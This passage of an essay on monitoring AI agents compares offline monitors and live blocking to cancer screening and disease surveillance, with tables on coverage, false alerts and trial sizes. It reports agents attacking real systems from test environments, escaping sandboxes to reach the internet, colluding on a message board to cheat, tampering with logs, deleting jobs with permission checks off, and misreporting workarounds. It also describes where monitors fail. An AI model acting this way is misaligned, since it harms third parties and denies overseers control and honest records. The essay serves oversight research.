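The second row mostly reflects the instructions the models received. The classifiers flagged the runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would also have stopped harmless runs of the same exercises. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. Had they been active in the 141,006 tests that Anthropic searched in July, they might have halted nearly all of them to prevent six harmful runs. Even when the researchers scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the model reached the internet.

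Auto mode denies individual actions but lets the agent continue. In a few replays, Claude Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar, which auto mode usually denied again. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly left the real company alone. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped both attacks. The research model was barely affected, perhaps because auto mode was instructed not to block intended parts of such exercises. When the conduct is serious, ending the task seems safer than denying one action, because an agent that keeps running can keep trying.

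False alerts are much more disruptive when a monitor blocks runs live. An offline false alert takes a few minutes to read, or no time if nobody opens it. If the monitor in the invented week blocked live, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless runs a week. The second-stage filter could cut this to about 500, but only if it were fast enough to check each flagged run while the agent waited.

For this reason, live blocking is best suited to narrow rules that harmless work rarely breaks, such as a ban on internet connections from a sealed environment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends deciding where to use real-time checks based on the stakes, how reversible the action is and how much freedom the agent has. Its examples of irreversible actions are making payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. Work in a test environment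 is easier to reverse, so offline review may be enough there. Offline review is also useful for detecting dishonest reporting, which a monitor may be able to recognise only from the whole transcript.

### Prevention through tighter permissions

If the storage agent had lacked permission to switch off backups, it could not have caused a permanent loss, and nobody would have needed to catch it. Anthropic likewise believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It now asks outside testers to isolate the environments by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look for workarounds.

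Clear instructions can also prevent harm, but unlike a blocked network connection, their effect can fade during a long run. Anthropic replayed the incidents from chosen points with edited transcripts. In the original version of one scene, Claude Opus 4.7 continued to act against the real company in 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator prohibited it. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

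Isolation can fail too. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a supposedly sealed environment. The company has since built offline training environments and had its strongest models attack them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, those models found new routes to the internet. Companies therefore still need monitoring after they tighten permissions, partly to show where the restrictions don't work.

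### Why early finds are a weak substitute: the NHS-Galleri trial

A recent trial of a cancer blood test found many more cancers through screening without reducing the number diagnosed late. NHS-Galleri enrolled about 142,000 adults in England aged 50 or over with no cancer symptoms. All of them gave blood three times, a year apart. Researchers tested the blood of a randomly chosen half with Galleri, which looks for signs of many cancers in fragments of DNA. Both groups continued their usual screening. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports how many cancers doctors diagnosed.

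| | Galleri and usual screening | Usual screening only |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | 1,173 | 290 |
| Cancers found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 |
| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 |

Screening found 883 more cancers in the Galleri group than in the control group, four times as many. But the Galleri group had only 237 more cancers in total, which suggests that doctors would have diagnosed about 650 of the 883 during the trial anyway. The other 237 may be cancers that would have surfaced later, or overdiagnosed ones that would never have surfaced. Only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each kind.

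The trial's main aim was to reduce diagnoses of 12 cancers at stages III and IV, when the disease is advanced. The researchers had hoped for a reduction of 20%. The Galleri group had 3% more of these diagnoses, according to the summary of the September paper in Levin-Scherz's *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (2026). LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.14 for the ratio between the groups, so a reduction as large as 20% is very unlikely.

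The results for stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, were more encouraging. Stage IV diagnoses were 14% lower, though Levin-Scherz notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Emergency diagnoses were 20% lower. Some patients may have benefited because doctors caught their cancer at stage III instead of stage IV, which would not improve the combined figure. But the trial was too small to show whether the test saves lives, and an editorial published with the paper gave an "unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

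Even a clear fall in late-stage cancers might not have shown that the test prevents deaths. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* describes an analysis of five cancers for which trials had measured both late-stage diagnoses and deaths. The researchers doubted that a fall in late-stage diagnoses could predict a fall in deaths for a test that covers many cancers. GRAIL, the company behind Galleri, defends its choice of endpoint and points out that the analysis was based on tests for single cancers.

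A monitor's confirmed cases are like the cancers found by screening. If a company introduces a monitor and confirms four times as many cases, it has learned that the monitor finds cases, but not that it prevents harm. A shift from severe cases to mild ones would be better evidence, like a shift from late-stage to early-stage cancers, but it could also happen because the monitor finds more mild cases that would have stayed mild.

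### How to test whether a monitor reduces harm

The most direct test is to compare harm in monitored work with harm in similar work without the monitor. A company could randomly assign teams to work with or without the monitor. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning single transcripts, because an engineer who hears about one alert may change how they use every agent.

Leaving dangerous agents unmonitored would be hard to justify. The NHS-Galleri trial avoided the equivalent problem by adding the new test to usual care. A company could similarly review every team's agents offline and add live blocking for half of the teams. The company's trial would measure only the extra benefit of live blocking.

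A company that can't cover every team at once can also introduce the monitor to teams in random order, and each week compare harm in the teams that have it with harm in those still waiting. Comparing harm before and after the monitor is introduced would be less reliable, because a new model or a change in permissions could easily have a larger effect than the monitor.

The company also needs to count harm the same way in both groups. Otherwise, the monitored teams will seem to have more incidents because the monitor finds them. The company could count events that people notice without the monitor, such as lost data, emergency repairs and complaints from outsiders. At the end of the trial, it could also run the same search over both groups' stored transcripts.

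The main obstacle is that serious harm is rare. By a standard calculation, a trial with two equal groups needs about 70 harmful incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that monitoring halves the harm. To detect a reduction of one-fifth, it needs about 630. The table shows how long this would take at the company in the invented week if its ten cases a week were divided equally between the groups.

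| Share of cases that do harm if nobody intervenes | To detect a halving of harm | To detect a one-fifth reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 9 weeks | about 70 weeks |
| One in ten | about 90 weeks | about 13 years |

Real trials would take longer because incidents cluster within teams. A large company could probably test whether monitoring reduces fairly common harms, such as destroyed work, but not whether it prevents a catastrophe.

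For the gravest harms, a company can at least test whether its response is fast enough. Staff could simulate attacks in a sealed environment, each with a known point at which the harm would become irreversible, and record how often someone stops the agent in time. If they succeeded in 12 of 20 drills, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 36% to 81%. A low rate would show that alerts were arriving too late to prevent the harm, though the drills would not show how often real attacks occur or how closely they resemble the simulated ones.

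## Allow for partial coverage and many copies of one model

A cancer screening programme can't find a tumour in someone who never attends. The equivalent of attendance for a monitor is coverage, the share of agents' work that it reads. In the invented week, the monitor has read everything so far, but real monitors read some kinds of work completely and others hardly at all.

The table gives the sampling rates in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as listed by ai.rud.is. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. The last two columns are calculated from the rates, assuming that Anthropic samples each action independently.

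| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share sampled | Chance of reading at least one of 10 relevant actions | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output-reading | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output-reading | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Potentially impactful actions, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt-reading | 25% | 94% | almost 100% |
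| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt-reading | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| All other traffic | Prompt-reading | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

If the monitor samples a share r of actions, the chance that it reads at least one of k relevant actions is 1 − (1 − r)^k. For ten relevant actions, that chance is 94% at a 25% sampling rate (1 − 0.75^10) and 2% at a 0.2% rate (1 − 0.998^10). If the misconduct is a single command, the chance of reading it is just the sampling rate.

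These chances may be underestimates for long runs. The prompt for each new action usually includes a record of the earlier ones, so one sampled action can show the monitor much of the run. Anthropic reported in April that its 25% sample therefore covers most prompts from the common scaffolds. The prompt-reading monitor also receives everything that the output-reading monitor flags. But a monitor may not flag every harmful action it reads.

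When reviewers can't read every alert, monitoring only a sample of transcripts can find about as many real cases as monitoring all of them. If the company in the invented week monitored a random tenth of its transcripts, the sample would contain about one real case, and about 51 alerts would get past the filter. The reviewers could read nearly all of these and would still reach about 0.7 real cases, the same as with full coverage. Full coverage is more useful when reviewers read the highest-scoring alerts first, because it gives them more alerts to choose from.

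### Agents outside the monitor

That calculation depends on the sample being random. People who miss screening are rarely a random sample, and they may be at higher risk, like the low-income Koreans in the thyroid study.

Agents outside a monitor's coverage can also be riskier than those inside it. ai.rud.is recounts a case from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log or monitor this employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off. These agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

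Staff found out only because of the deletion. In the two deletions described earlier, the monitor raised an alert and the filter discarded it, but here there was no alert. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

New blocking controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These priorities seem right because the unusual set-up that put the agents outside the monitor also removed a protection.

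A company can have high coverage and still miss many cases. If it monitors 95% of its transcripts but half of the real cases are in the other 5%, the monitor can find at most half of them, however accurate it is. The company could look for such gaps by comparing the monitor's records with an independent list of agents, perhaps drawn from computing bills or access logs, much as screening programmes check attendance against a population register.

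### One case as evidence about every copy

Many agents are copies of one model, so if one copy misbehaves, the others probably have the same tendency. A single confirmed case can therefore justify changing the permissions or training of all of them. In population screening, by contrast, a tumour in one patient is very little evidence about whether the next patient has one. A contaminated batch of vaccine is a closer comparison, since one bad vial is a reason to recall the batch.

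The Claude Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of the same test, and Anthropic reports that the model attacked the same real target in all four. Anyone who found one of those runs had good reason to look for others.

In the invented week, reviewers reach only about 7% of real cases, mostly because they can't read all the alerts. Finding one case therefore suggests there were about 14, although the true number could be anywhere from one to about 80.

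Copies can still behave differently in different circumstances. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which tests a model's behaviour in many scenarios, didn't detect this harmful behaviour, but its monitoring did. A confirmed case is therefore stronger evidence about copies doing similar work with similar instructions, tools and memory than about other copies.

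### Would a model that misbehaves once do so again?

Anthropic argues that, because a model has many copies, offline monitoring can work even if it misses individual attacks. A model that attacks at least once would probably attack several times, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice and respond.

In the invented week, each of the ten cases has about a 7% chance of reaching a reviewer. If the chances are independent, and the reviewer recognises every real case, the chance of at least one find is:

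1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52% in one week, and 1 − 0.93^40 ≈ 95% in four weeks

A pipeline that loses 93% of cases would therefore probably still reveal within a month that the model misbehaves. This is the main reason not to judge a monitor only by the share of cases it finds.

Anthropic expects repeated attacks because copies decide more or less independently. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is highest when p = 1/n. That maximum is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as the number grows. So even a model with the best possible rate for attacking exactly once would more often attack either never or at least twice. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to choose its rate so well.

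If a model has many opportunities to attack and attacks once on average, there is a 37% chance that it never attacks, a 37% chance that it attacks once and a 26% chance that it attacks more than once. A model that has attacked is therefore more likely than not to have done so only once.

| Average number of attacks | None | Exactly one | Two or more | Chance of two or more, given at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
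| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 10 | almost 0% | under 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The argument is convincing for habits but weak for acts so rare that a company would expect at most one while the model is in use. Large companies use their models so much that even an uncommon habit will recur. Anthropic's pipeline found Claude Mythos Preview being dishonest about its workarounds, or making them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of its responses. At 0.0002%, 10 million responses would contain 20 cases.

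### Where the argument breaks down

**Misses can share a cause.** The 95% figure assumes that misses are independent. That is reasonable for alerts that reviewers leave unread at random, but not for a blind spot in the monitor or the filter. Suppose all the cases involve one kind of behaviour, which the monitor and the filter each either always recognise or never recognise. If there is a 72% chance that both recognise it (90% × 80%), the chance of finding a case within four weeks drops from 95% to 71%, and it can never exceed 72%, however long the company waits.

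Copies of one model make this kind of failure more likely. If one copy's reasoning persuades a monitor that real systems are simulated, other copies' reasoning may well persuade it too. The commentator thezvi similarly argues that although Anthropic's second-stage filter can probably lose true alerts at random without much harm, losing them in a predictable pattern is a real problem.

Agents may also influence one another. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test. They had a universal cheat within four hours, and 700 agents joined the resulting attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that couldn't recognise the shared method would have had far fewer than 1,200 independent chances to catch the cheating.

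Messages between copies can also make misconduct easier to find, because they leave traces. Anthropic argues that if a plan spread to hundreds of copies over several days, an operator or researcher would probably come across it. Discovery helps only if the plan takes days to carry out or the damage can be repaired.

**The first act may be irreversible.** With a 7% chance of finding each case, a company misses 13 on average before it finds one. That may be acceptable if the model skipped tests, but not if it deleted customers' data. Anthropic excludes unrecoverable actions from its argument, along with attacks in which the first act changes the model or its instructions in a way that discourages later ones. It also excludes strategic sandbagging, where a model deliberately does poor work, because individual transcripts may not reveal it.

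**The model may behave differently where it is watched.** If agents behave better under observation, clean transcripts from monitored work are weak evidence about unmonitored work, and reading more of them won't help. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring, although its models didn't mention the important weaknesses when asked to guess them. thezvi recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of inspection, so that no kind of work is predictably unwatched.

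Detecting misbehaviour is also useful only if somebody recognises its importance. In May, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication, but nobody escalated it. thezvi doubts that a dangerous form of misalignment would look different from the misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate.

### Surveillance needs only some of the cases

For these reasons, monitoring looks more like disease surveillance than screening. A screening programme fails a patient if it misses their cancer, but epidemiologists tracking influenza can miss most infections and still learn that an outbreak has begun, as long as the cases they count are reasonably representative.

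The comparison changes what a company should require of its monitor:

| Criterion | To stop each harmful act | To learn how a model behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | High | Can be low if it is stable and misses are independent |
| Coverage | Every agent that could do serious harm | A random sample of every kind of work |
| Reviewers | Enough to read every serious alert | Enough to confirm some cases |
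| Speed | Before the harm becomes irreversible | Days or weeks may be soon enough |
| Case definition | Clear enough for reviewers to act on | Clear, and the same from one period to the next |
| Response | Stop the agent | Change the model, its permissions or its tasks |

The first four criteria are less strict for surveillance than for screening, but the last two are not. A company that can't say what counts as a case won't know whether misconduct is increasing, and learning that a model misbehaves doesn't prevent more misconduct unless someone changes the model or how staff use it. Surveillance has a stricter requirement for which agents are monitored, because watching only the riskiest ones can be useful for screening but gives a distorted picture of how the model usually behaves.

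Counts of cases need adjustment too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI and how often that use does harm. They propose estimating trends in harm and in use separately. Their scheme also has an "Unclassifiable" category.

The same problem arises inside a company. Suppose it finds 20 cases in January, when it monitors 10% of 1,000,000 transcripts, and 60 in June, when it monitors 20% of 2,000,000. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 15 per 100,000 monitored transcripts. Even the rates are comparable only if the monitor, filter and reviewers are as sensitive in June as in January.

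Surveillance also needs enough cases to separate a trend from chance. One find can show that a behaviour exists, but measuring a change takes much longer. By the same calculation as for the trials in the previous section, a company needs about 70 finds in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that misconduct has doubled. The invented company, with 0.7 finds a week before the change, would need about 33 weeks of data before it and 33 after. Surveillance of very rare conduct is therefore more useful for finding new problems than for measuring whether a remedy has worked.

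### Looking back through the records

Coverage gaps are much less serious when the unmonitored work is at least logged, because a company can search its agents' stored transcripts for a warning sign it learns about later. A doctor usually can't do this for everyone who has already had a check-up. A monitor that originally read 0.2% of some traffic can read all of it later, once the company knows from a confirmed case what to look for.

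Anthropic had to look back in this way after a mistake with its biological safeguards, which block dangerous requests as users make them. From May 2025 until April 2026, traffic from its human-feedback vendors ran without these safeguards. The traffic totaled about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that disabled the safeguards also stopped the company from recording which exchanges they would have flagged. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

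A later search can't prevent harm that has already happened, and it can only cover what was recorded. Anthropic says that it logs all training runs, most evaluation runs, and most of the non-coding work that it leaves out of offline monitoring. The agents that deleted the jobs were among those it didn't log. Greenblatt reports that the cheating agents tried to tamper with their logs. A company should therefore keep transcripts where its agents can't alter them, and give unlogged agents the least access.

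### Re-running an agent to confirm a case

Unlike a doctor, a company can also return an agent to the moment before it misbehaved and see whether it does so again. Anthropic calls this resampling, and used it to test notices and reminders in the replays described earlier. Researchers can run a small controlled experiment on a single case by editing what the model has just read and comparing many continuations.

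Resampling a transcript can overturn the impression that the original gives. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into third-party systems but stopped when it realised that they were real. When researchers resampled the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the other runs. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. A reviewer who saw only the original transcript might have thought that the model would reliably stop once it understood the situation.

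Resampling can also test an innocent explanation. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated, so its attack might have been an honest mistake. Researchers returned it to the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package and added evidence that the systems were real. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, roughly as often as before. When a message made clear that the host was on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Mistaken belief therefore seems to explain only part of its behavior.

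As a confirmatory test, resampling has several limits:

- **The replay starts partway through.** The model may continue misconduct simply because the transcript already contains some, so the result doesn't show how often it would start from the beginning.
- **The surroundings are imitations.** In longer replays, another Claude model invents the results of each action, and the agent may respond differently to a real system.
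- **AI models grade most of the results.** Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.
- **A clean set of replays proves little.** If the model doesn't repeat the behaviour in 20 replays, the true rate from that point could still be as high as 14%.

Researchers choose the starting point after something has gone wrong, so a model that misbehaves in half of the replays doesn't misbehave in half of its ordinary work. Resampling estimates how other copies would act in the same situation, but the company still needs its monitoring data to learn how often that situation arises.

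Researchers can also stop a replay and question the model, but the answers depend on how they ask. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

Outside investigators cannot do any of this without access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the people who examined the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved. According to The Decoder, METR now wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened.
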